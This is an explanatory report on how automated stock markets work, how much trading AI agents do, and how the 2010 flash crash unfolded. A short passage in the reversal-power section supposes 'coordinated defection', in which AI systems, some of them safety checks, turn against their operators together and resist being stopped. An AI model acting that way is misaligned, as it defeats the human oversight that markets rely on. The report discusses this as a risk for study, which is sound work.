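# Automated Trading and Human Control: How Markets Stop and Reverse Their Algorithms, and Whether AI Systems Could Defeat the Safeguards

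## How an automated stock market works

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size and destination. This is the normal way to trade in large stock markets, and someone who sells shares today will usually deal with no other person. The buyer is often a program, and a computer at the exchange matches the buy and sell orders. People still choose what to own, write the programs and set limits on them. When something goes badly wrong, people also halt trading and sometimes cancel completed trades.

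For most of the history of stock exchanges, people did all of this by shouting bids and offers on a trading floor. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began sending orders to its floor electronically in the 1970s. Computers that matched buyers with sellers arrived in the United States in the early 1980s, according to *CoinTossX* (2021), a paper on exchange software, and at first they only supplemented the floor. Electronic rivals to the old exchanges spread in the 1990s. In 2001, US markets began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which cut what a dealer could earn on each trade and probably encouraged big investors to let programs split up their orders. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over most of the dealing, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). These firms' programs trade very fast, hold positions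 briefly, and send and cancel many orders.

### From the fund to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund's portfolio manager decides, perhaps over weeks, to sell 100,000 shares that trade at $50, worth $5 million in total. The manager enters the order in the fund's order management system, software that checks it against the fund's rules and legal obligations before it goes to a trading desk. A trader there chooses a broker and one of the broker's execution algorithms, which are programs that split a large order into small ones and place them over time. The trader also sets a start and end time and, if the fund wants them, a minimum price and a maximum percentage of the stock's trading volume that the order can make up.

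From that point the program makes most of the decisions. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) examines 2.3 million orders that 961 institutions gave to one large US broker between 2012 and 2016. The average order was for $287,000 of stock, took 84 minutes and made up 4.8% of the trading in that stock while it ran. The broker's programs split these orders into more than 300 million smaller ones, about 130 for each original order, and chose the price, timing and venue of each. The fund's trader can watch this on a screen and stop it.

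Several standard designs pace the selling differently. A time-weighted program (TWAP) spreads the shares evenly over the period, while a volume-weighted one (VWAP) sells more when the market is busier. A percent-of-volume program (POV) keeps its trades to a fixed share of market volume. The pension fund's order is about 17 times the average order in Beason and Wahal's data. If the program holds it to 5% of volume, the order will be finished after two million shares have traded, which takes about half a day in a stock that trades four million shares daily.

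Each small order leaves under the broker's name, so the broker's computers first check it against limits on things like size and price. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that the trading firm Knight Capital commissioned around 2010, warned of risks to the whole system when brokers with little capital let electronic traders into the market without adequate real-time controls. The broker also owes the client a duty of "best execution", which requires it to take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result. *Best execution in UK listed cash equities* (2025), a review of eight banks by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that they monitor orders in real time against preset thresholds, and that crossing a threshold sometimes stops an order automatically. All this takes little time; TradeStation, a US broker, gives about 63 milliseconds as its average time to execute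 an order at the market price in early 2026.

### The order book

At the exchange, the order reaches the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. It keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. Under a fixed rule, the best price trades first, and at equal prices the earliest order does. Nobody at the exchange judges the individual trade. NYSE reports that in the first quarter of 2026, the median delay through its gateway was 34 microseconds (millionths of a second) on the faster of two connection types, although one message in a thousand took more than 4,700 microseconds.

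The other party to many of these trades is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. A market maker might bid $50.00 for the fund's shares and offer to sell them at $50.01. The table shows an invented set of bids, with market makers' bids listed separately from everyone else's.

| Bid price | Shares bid for by market makers | Shares bid for by others | Running total |
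|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| $49.99 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| $49.98 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| $49.97 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| $49.96 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 75,000 |
| $49.95 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| $49.50 | 0 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| $49.00 | 0 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| $48.00 | 0 | 40,000 | 180,000 |

If the fund sold all 100,000 shares at once, it would use up every bid from $50.00 down to $49.95. The price would fall five cents, or 0.1%, and the fund would receive about $3,250 less than $5 million.

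Without the market makers, the same order would push the price down much further. Other investors want only 20,000 shares at $49.95 or better, so the rest would sell to the few bids below that, the last of them at $48.00. The price would fall 4% and the sale would cost the fund about $115,650, some 35 times as much as before, although nothing about the company has changed. If the fund had set a lowest acceptable price of $49.95, it would have avoided most of that loss but been left with 80,000 unsold shares. Liquidity is how much traders can trade quickly without moving the price far, and market makers supply four fifths of it near the current price in this order book.

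Market makers can usually cancel their bids at any time. They always run the risk that a seller knows something they don't. The gap between their buying and selling prices partly compensates them for that risk, and heavy selling gives them reason to think it has grown. A market maker who has just bought 80,000 shares in a falling market may also prefer to sell some before bidding for more. Aldridge notes that high-frequency traders amplified the crash of May 2010 as liquidity disappeared, but did not start it.

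An execution algorithm exists largely to avoid emptying the book in this way. It sells a few hundred shares at a time, which gives new bids time to arrive. Most of its small orders don't take an existing bid. In Beason and Wahal's data, 65% of the orders with a fixed price limit waited in the book for someone else to trade with them. Waiting orders still move quotes, because other programs read the book. An order priced to trade at once moved quotes by about 0.02% within ten seconds of its arrival, which is one cent on a $50 share. An order that joined the queue moved them by a little under half a cent on the same share.

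### How fast the other side moves

A market maker's program has to detect a change in the book, decide how to respond, and get a new order or a cancellation to the exchange. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that this loop typically takes about 29 microseconds, of which the decision takes only a few. Some firms are faster. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) counts around ten that react in under 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the most active products at Eurex, a derivatives exchange. The exchange's equipment accounts for at least 2,787 of those nanoseconds, which leaves about 40 for the firm.

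Speed matters because news makes old quotes wrong. When a public signal lowers the value of a share, a firm can profit by selling to anyone still bidding the old price. Market makers race to cancel those bids before other firms can trade against them. *Packets, Transactions and Queues (2026)* summarises a study of the London Stock Exchange that found about one such race per minute in each large UK stock. The typical race lasted five to ten microseconds, too short for a person to take part in or even notice, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. However, Deutsche Börse warns its customers that messages queue up in a sudden burst of orders, so placing or withdrawing an order takes longer.

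### After the trade

A trade at the exchange is still only a promise by one side to deliver shares and by the other to pay for them. In the United States, the promise goes to a clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). According to a 2022 rule proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, the NSCC becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it guarantees each trade as soon as it has validated the details. If the market maker's firm goes bankrupt that evening, the seller's side still gets its money. Members of the clearing house pay into a fund that helps to cover such a default.

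The clearing house then nets each broker's trades for the day. A broker that bought 900,000 shares of a company and sold one million owes 100,000 shares, however many trades it made. DTCC, the clearing house's parent company, says in *National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC)* that netting cuts the value of the payments members must make by 98% on an average day.

Settlement, the final exchange of shares for money, takes place one business day after the trade. The standard was two business days until 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's bulletin *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*. A central depository moves the shares between accounts in its electronic records. A pension fund usually keeps its shares at a custodian bank, so the fund or its adviser must also confirm the details of the trade and authorise the bank to settle. Software does much of this work, but the SEC noted that some firms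 were still sending trade details by fax or email as late as 2022. The slowest steps, which also involve the most people, are at the start and end of the process an order goes through.

### Kinds of trading program

The pension fund's program is an execution algorithm, which carries out a decision to sell that someone else has already made. The market maker's program has no order to complete and makes its money on the gap between buying and selling prices. Beason and Wahal point out that execution algorithms also supply liquidity when their orders wait in the book, but only as a by-product of trying to avoid paying that gap.

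Other programs decide what to buy or sell. A fixed-rule strategy follows instructions that a person wrote. One old example compares the price of a stock-index future with the prices of the shares in the index, then buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other when the difference exceeds the cost of trading. In a strategy learned from data, people choose the data, the goal and the limits, and a training process finds the rule. The firm can test how such a program behaves but may not be able to explain why it made a particular trade.

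The term "high-frequency trading" can apply to programs of more than one of these kinds, because it describes speed and style, not purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) observed that the term has no precise legal definition. A program's purpose still matters for stability. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms have improved liquidity in ordinary conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

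The newest automated traders are AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that take a series of actions by themselves towards a goal. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons about a decision, trades and learns from the result. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, places agents third in a sequence, after fixed-rule algorithms and machine learning. Gong says the big change is how much of the work is automated. Earlier programs automated a rule or a prediction, whereas an agent can go from reading the news to placing the order. Gong expects that, in the near term, people will supervise agents and keep them within narrow bounds.

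Some LLM agents already trade with little supervision, though in cryptocurrency and not in shares. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days. Each user set five sliders, such as risk and trade size, and could add a strategy in plain words. The agent then chose to buy, sell or wait about once every five minutes. A 29-microsecond loop could run ten million times in that interval, so these agents are too slow to replace a market maker's program and come closer to replacing a portfolio manager.

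### Reversal power and coordinated defection

Reversal power is people's practical ability to stop an automated system, undo what it did and run the activity without it. In the pension fund's case, stopping the program is easier than undoing its trades. The trader can cancel the orders for the unsold shares, the broker can cut the program off with a kill switch, and the exchange can pause trading in the stock with a circuit breaker. The exchange can also cancel completed trades under certain conditions, but by then the clearing house has guaranteed them and the buyers may have resold the shares.

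Running the market without the machines is even harder. NYSE shut its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but electronic trading continued. SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's trade association, recorded a spike in trading volumes that quarter. The closure showed that the market could run without people on the floor, whereas reversal power requires people to be able to run it without the machines. According to figures in the SEC proposal, the clearing house alone was handling about 106 million transactions on an average day around that time, which no staff could process by hand.

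Coordinated defection is a hypothetical event in which many AI systems turn against their operators at the same time and support one another in doing so. It differs from correlated behaviour, where many systems do the same thing at once, whether or not they intend to. Barton and colleagues observed correlated behaviour when 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. All of the agents ran on the same language model and traded in the same small market, which may be enough to explain the purchases.

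The difference matters because the safeguards along an order's path back one another up. The broker's limits catch the fund's faulty program, and the exchange can halt a stock when the broker's limits fail. This works when the faults are independent and the checking systems are sound. If systems defected together, some of the checking systems might be among them, and the group could react to each attempt to stop it.

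How did people keep the power to reverse what happens in markets where programs make most of the decisions, faster than any person can? And would that power, which people built up in response to errors and ordinary fraud, survive coordinated defection?

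## How much of trading is automated and what people still decide

Programs place nearly all individual orders in large stock markets. The broker's programs that Beason and Wahal studied sent about 130 small orders for each order an institution gave them, so about 99% of the orders in that data came from a program. But those programs did not choose which shares to buy or sell. Most published estimates of automated trading measure a share of trading volume, so they are little help in determining who decided what.

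### Why published shares differ

The estimates also differ, often because researchers count different things. Suppose that shares worth $100 million are traded in one day, as follows.

| The two sides of the trade | Value traded |
|---|---|
| High-frequency firm and execution algorithm | $50 million |
| High-frequency firm and person | $20 million |
| Two execution algorithms | $16 million |
| Execution algorithm and person | $4 million |
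| Two people | $10 million |

High-frequency firms took part in 70% of this trading. But every trade has a buyer and a seller, and if we count the two sides separately, high-frequency firms did only 35% of the buying and selling, and algorithms of any kind did 78%. At least one algorithm took part in 90% of the trading, and 66% had an algorithm on both sides. Any of these five figures could accurately be called the automated share of the market, depending on what is counted.

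Estimates of high-frequency trading also depend heavily on who counts as a high-frequency trader. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, compared two definitions in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), using 100 shares from nine countries in May 2013. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. The share rose to 43% when ESMA counted any firm that was very quick to change or cancel its orders, which brought in the fast trading desks of investment banks. The same two groups sent 58% and 76% of all orders. These shares are higher because high-frequency programs cancel so many of the orders they send.

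### Estimates for shares, currencies and bonds

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) said that estimates of high-frequency trading in US shares were typically 50% of volume or higher, citing articles in Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* rather than the SEC's own measurements. A 2016 overview by the Congressional Research Service put high-frequency trading at roughly 55% of trading in US shares and 40% in European ones. These figures exclude the algorithms that funds use to execute their orders, so the share of US trading with an algorithm on at least one side is probably well above 55%. The figures are at least a decade old.

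No original measurement can be found for the common claim that algorithms do "60 to 80 per cent" of trading. The range may combine estimates from 2009, when high-frequency trading was near its peak in US shares. TABB Group, a consultancy, put high-frequency trading at 73% of US volume that summer, and Reuters put it at 60% in December. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) then cited 73% as a possible figure for algorithmic trading in general, though it acknowledged in a footnote that the estimate was for high-frequency trading, which is only one part of it. These are rough estimates for one country, so they give little support for applying the range to all markets.

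India is better documented, because its National Stock Exchange (NSE) publishes data. Algorithms did about 54% of share trading there by value by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. It reports that people did most of the share trading until 2023–24, longer than in any other part of the exchange. NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over*, which draws on the same exchange's data, gives 57% for shares in April 2025 and nearly 70% for futures and options in the year to March. Algorithms do less of the trading at BSE, the country's older exchange, where Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* puts the figure at around 40%.

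Much of the rest is ordinary people trading by hand. Individuals did 33.1% of the buying and selling of shares at NSE between April and June 2026, and firms trading their own money did 33.9%, according to the exchange's monthly review, *Market Pulse* (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026). Moneycontrol puts the use of algorithms among individuals below 10%. If individuals do at least 90% of their trading by hand, algorithms can account for at most about 70% of the total, even if everyone else's trading is fully automated.

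Some other NSE figures show how orders reach the exchange rather than how many are automated. Systems run by brokers' dealers handled more than 60% of share turnover in the year to March 2015, but only about 25.1% in the year to March 2026, according to *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026). A customer who places an order through a phone app bypasses the dealer without using a trading algorithm. Co-location, where a firm keeps its computers in the exchange's own data centre, is a better sign of automation because a firm has little reason to pay for it without a fast program. It accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover in the first months of the financial year that began in April 2026, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (TradingQnA, 2026), a forum summary of the exchange's data.

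In foreign exchange, the automated share again depends on what is counted. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) found that by the end of 2007, an algorithm was on at least one side of about 60% of euro–dollar trading and about 80% of euro–yen trading on EBS, an electronic platform used mainly by banks. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), by a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements, estimated that execution algorithms handled 10% to 20% of worldwide spot trading (trading for immediate delivery). That estimate leaves out the programs that banks and trading firms use to quote prices and covers the whole spot market, including parts that are less automated than EBS.

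For US government bonds, the nearest equivalent comes from a joint report by five public bodies, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). It found that principal trading firms, which trade their own money and mostly use fast automated strategies, did more than half of the trading in Treasury futures and on the electronic platforms where dealers trade with one another. That figure does not cover the large part of the bond market in which dealers trade directly with customers such as pension funds.

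### The ladder of decisions

The automated share of trading volume doesn't show who chose a strategy or who can stop it. The decisions involved can be arranged as a ladder of six, from placing a single order at the bottom to the power to stop the strategy at the top. The table applies this ladder to the pension fund's sale of 100,000 shares and to a typical high-frequency market maker.

| Decision | The pension fund's sale | A high-frequency market maker |
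|---|---|---|
| Order placement | The broker's program | The firm's program |
| Timing | The trader sets the start and end, and the program picks the moments between | The firm's program |
| Strategy | The portfolio manager | People design or train it, and the program applies it |
| Allocation of capital | The fund's managers and trustees | The firm's managers, who set limits for each program |
| Choice of goals | The trustees, within the law | The firm's owners |
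| Power to stop | The trader, the broker and the exchange | The firm's staff, its broker and the exchange, along with automatic limits |

In institutional trading, programs do almost all of the order placement and most of the timing. The main exception is small investors, many of whom still decide when to trade and leave only the choice of venue to their broker's software.

It is harder to judge how much of strategy is automated. When a program follows fixed rules, a person may have written them years ago, and the program then decides on each trade without human approval. When the rules come from training a model, more of the strategy is automated, even if the trading looks the same from outside. An index fund's manager buys whatever the index contains, so very little human judgement goes into each purchase, but no AI has replaced that judgement. People wrote the index's rules, and anyone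 can read them. Funds that track NSE's Nifty indices held $97.2 billion at the end of May 2026, according to Patnaik and colleagues.

People still make most of the decisions above the level of strategy. A trading firm's managers choose how much money each program may risk. A program can move that money between positions, but it normally can't raise its own limit. People also set the goals, usually the owners or the clients whose money is being traded.

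Banks and exchanges deliberately automate some decisions to stop trading, banks through preset thresholds and exchanges through circuit breakers. People can also stop a program that has not crossed a threshold, and they normally decide when a failed program may restart.

"Near-total delegation" is therefore accurate for placing orders, roughly half true for strategy, and wrong for capital and goals. The higher decisions give people limited control over fast trading because they are made slowly. A manager might review a program's capital once a week, while a market maker's program reacts within microseconds. Someone who takes a minute to notice a fault has in practice delegated everything that happens in that minute, which is why firms and exchanges put automatic limits on trading programs. This delay doesn't mean people have lost control of the market as a whole, since they can still switch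 the program off and decline to fund it again.

### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents could take over more trading decisions than earlier programs did, but most large financial firms have not yet let them place trades.

The best evidence comes from the UK, where the central bank and the FCA published a joint survey in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports their answers:

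- 80% used agents to support people's decisions.
- 46% had agents that could act within preset rules.
- 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm could use agents in several ways. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms.

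These figures are shares of firms, so they don't measure the share of trading done by agents. The respondents included insurers as well as banks and investment firms, and the most common agents were for office productivity and writing code, so an agent that acts within preset rules may never handle an order. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, even counting their plans for the next year.

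Agents appear much more independent in other surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys define autonomy differently. If acting within preset rules counts, the UK figure is at least 46%, which is not far from 58%. Autonomous agents are expected to become mainstream in finance within five years, according to a global survey summarized in *An eye on AI in financial services* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

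JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on *Financial Times* reporting. This presumably refers to newer AI systems, since fixed-rule programs have made trading decisions at many firms for years. The same firms use AI agents heavily for research. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some of Citadel's investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that carry out research independently. Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from letting it form the investment case.

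Traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). The restrictions at the large firms and the 9% in the UK survey support this expectation for the near future. But traders have an obvious interest in being right, and what firms allow today is weak evidence about what they will allow in five years.

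Small investors can already delegate more than these firms do. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its service, with safety controls and a live feed of what the agent does. The agent trades from a separate account and can spend only the money the customer has put there, as Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) explains. It can build a portfolio from scratch. According to The Information, no person has to approve each trade, and the agent can also see the customer's holdings in other Robinhood accounts.

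On the ladder, such an agent can take over order placement, timing and much of the strategy, while the customer still chooses the goal and the amount at risk. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, which is quick growth for six weeks. The number of accounts doesn't show the agents' share of the market, because it doesn't measure how much they trade and an account may hold very little money.

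People can also give up a decision without formally delegating it. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the investment firm Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees depend too heavily on what an AI produces. A portfolio manager who approves every AI recommendation is still officially in charge of strategy, and a survey about autonomy would count the AI as decision support.

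The UK survey gives some reason to worry about how closely firms monitor their AI systems. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. These firms can still switch an agent off, but many would depend on the supplier to tell them they should.

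## How trading algorithms cause a flash crash

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in price that mostly reverses soon afterwards. The best-documented one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The most important US stock-index future fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and within half an hour it had regained nearly all of the loss. No news explained either move. No AI agents were involved, and most of the trading programs that took part were doing ordinary jobs as people had set them up to do.

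The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, spent almost five months investigating. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Those findings remain the official account, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes them at length.

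### The sale of 75,000 contracts

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades electronically at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One E-mini is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so it was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, because the futures position gains when the shares fall. SPY, a fund that trades on the stock exchanges like a share, follows the same index.

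Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. The waiting bids for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The agencies did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual orders with several programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the 75,000 sold on 6 May took about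 20 minutes.

This setting is a problem because volume can rise without any increase in liquidity. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If trading firms then pass contracts back and forth and volume reaches 50,000, the program will sell 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

High-frequency firms were among the first buyers and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Other investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or the individual shares in the index, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

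Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated. Volume jumped, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and SPY fell with it.

By then few buyers remained. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly selling to one another, which the agencies' staff compared to passing a hot potato. Waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

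The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, less than half of the more than 80,000 sold by all the investors who were reducing their positions. Investors who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders and arbitrageurs had to absorb the other 30,000.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the exchange does this when a chain of stop orders would push the price more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Stop orders are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. During the pause the exchange doesn't match orders, but traders can still place, change and cancel them. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets one starting price, as it does each day.

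Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was close to its level before the fall.

The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold its last 40,000 contracts in those few minutes, more than it had sold during the decline, and the price rose anyway. The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself, because the same program did little harm when it sold faster after buyers had returned.

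The agencies' staff credited the pause with giving people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of SPY trades began reaching the public data feed late at about the time the crash started, and that the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. They suggest, as a preliminary idea, that traders may have stayed away until they could tell which prices were out of date, and they allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. The agencies' staff did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. Because the pause and the labelling came so close together, their timing alone can't show how much each contributed to the recovery.

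### How the crash reached individual shares

Many individual shares had their worst falls after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. The fall in the E-mini and SPY set off many of these pauses at around 2:45.

People then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told investigators that they worried about bad data, their own risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a hedge. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many returned with smaller or more cautious quotes, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to trading by hand, but could cover only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

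Sell orders kept coming, many from small investors' stop orders. Firms that normally buy small investors' shares themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges instead. When there were no real bids for a stock, a sell order traded against a stub quote, a placeholder price that a market maker posts to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some of these bids were for a penny. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point Apple shares traded at almost $100,000.

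These were extreme cases. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow reached 9,872.57 at 2:47, down 9.16% from the previous day's close. That drop was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

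The exchange's pause and the firms' pauses had opposite effects because the exchange stopped buyers and sellers together. A firm that paused its own program took its bids away and left everyone else's sell orders in place. One firm could do this safely, but the market couldn't cope when safeguards led so many firms to do it at once.

### What the account data showed

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but ended it with almost no position. They classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They based these labels on the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

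The 16 accounts did about 34% of all trading on those three days, but their combined holding never went much above 4,000 contracts, even on 6 May. The market makers' holding never exceeded 1,500. Both amounts were small compared with a sale of 75,000 contracts. A firm that buys and resells within seconds can add a lot to trading volume while absorbing very little of what a large seller is selling.

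The researchers then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. For the high-frequency traders, this relationship was almost the same during the fall as on the three days before. The market makers' pattern changed, and some of them did not trade at all that day.

On ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of the selling that took existing bids, but for 55% of the last 100 contracts sold in this way before the best bid fell. They often used up the last bids at a price. In a deep market this moves the price by one small step, but it probably mattered more on 6 May, when the next bids were thin as well.

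The finding that these traders behaved normally is evidence against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy. The traders may still have made the crash worse, since they sold 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, during another large drop in price. The data cover only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled bids or how quickly.

### Sarao's spoofing

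In April 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, of contributing to the crash. They said he had misled other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes the program Sarao used. It typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each at least three or four price steps above the lowest price on offer. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders and their programs saw what looked like heavy selling and expected the price to drop. When Sarao switched the program off, the price usually recovered, and he traded on the swings. He cancelled more than 99% of these orders. The CFTC estimated his average daily profit at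 about $530,000 across 12 days it chose as examples.

On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours. Its orders were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the order book, according to a court order that Hedgeweek describes. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his help in catching other cheats.

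Sarao's admission establishes that he moved the price, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found a growing excess of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash. But over several days of trading, they found that an excess that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official account fits the data. They could not rule out that some programs were watching for such an excess and, by reacting to it, drove other traders away.

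The timing also makes it hard to treat Sarao as the trigger. Cancelling fake sell orders should, if anything, help the price. The best case against him is that hours of false selling pressure had discouraged buyers by the time the large sale began, which would make him one contributor among several.

Sarao's program was dishonest, but he did not need a crash, because he made money from small price swings that he could repeat many times a day. Prosecutors accepted that greed was not his motive, according to LBC's *'Hound of Hounslow' trader Navinder Sarao, who caused 2010 flash crash* (2020), and he told them he saw trading as a video game in which he collected points. The fund company wanted a hedge, and the high-frequency firms wanted to avoid holding too many contracts. Nobody has shown that any program on 6 May aimed to damage the market or act against its operator.

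### The breakdown of arbitrage

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, instead attribute the crash to a failure of the links between markets. Normally, someone selling a large amount in one market can reach buyers in all the others, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller and resell elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market, and the same order pushes the price down much further.

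Arbitrage normally keeps prices for the same thing almost equal across markets, so a widening gap is a sign that it has weakened. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that such gaps became abnormally large seconds before the crash, both between the E-mini and SPY and between the exchanges that traded the 31 hardest-hit shares in the index. The shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

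The order of events fits the theory, though Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Whatever drove buyers away may also have driven away the arbitrageurs, in which case the gaps were an early symptom. The theory is compatible with the official explanation. A large sale does more damage if its seller can't reach buyers elsewhere, and the agencies' staff concluded that arbitrageurs had become unable or unwilling to buy enough.

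CME Group argued that its E-mini futures market was much deeper than the market for SPY, because in the worst minutes the E-mini's price moved within a range as small as 20% of SPY's. CME had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the official figures for the moment of the pause, 2:45:28, give it little support. The remaining bids then came to under 1,050 contracts in the E-mini and the equivalent of about 1,200 in SPY.

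### The arithmetic of feedback

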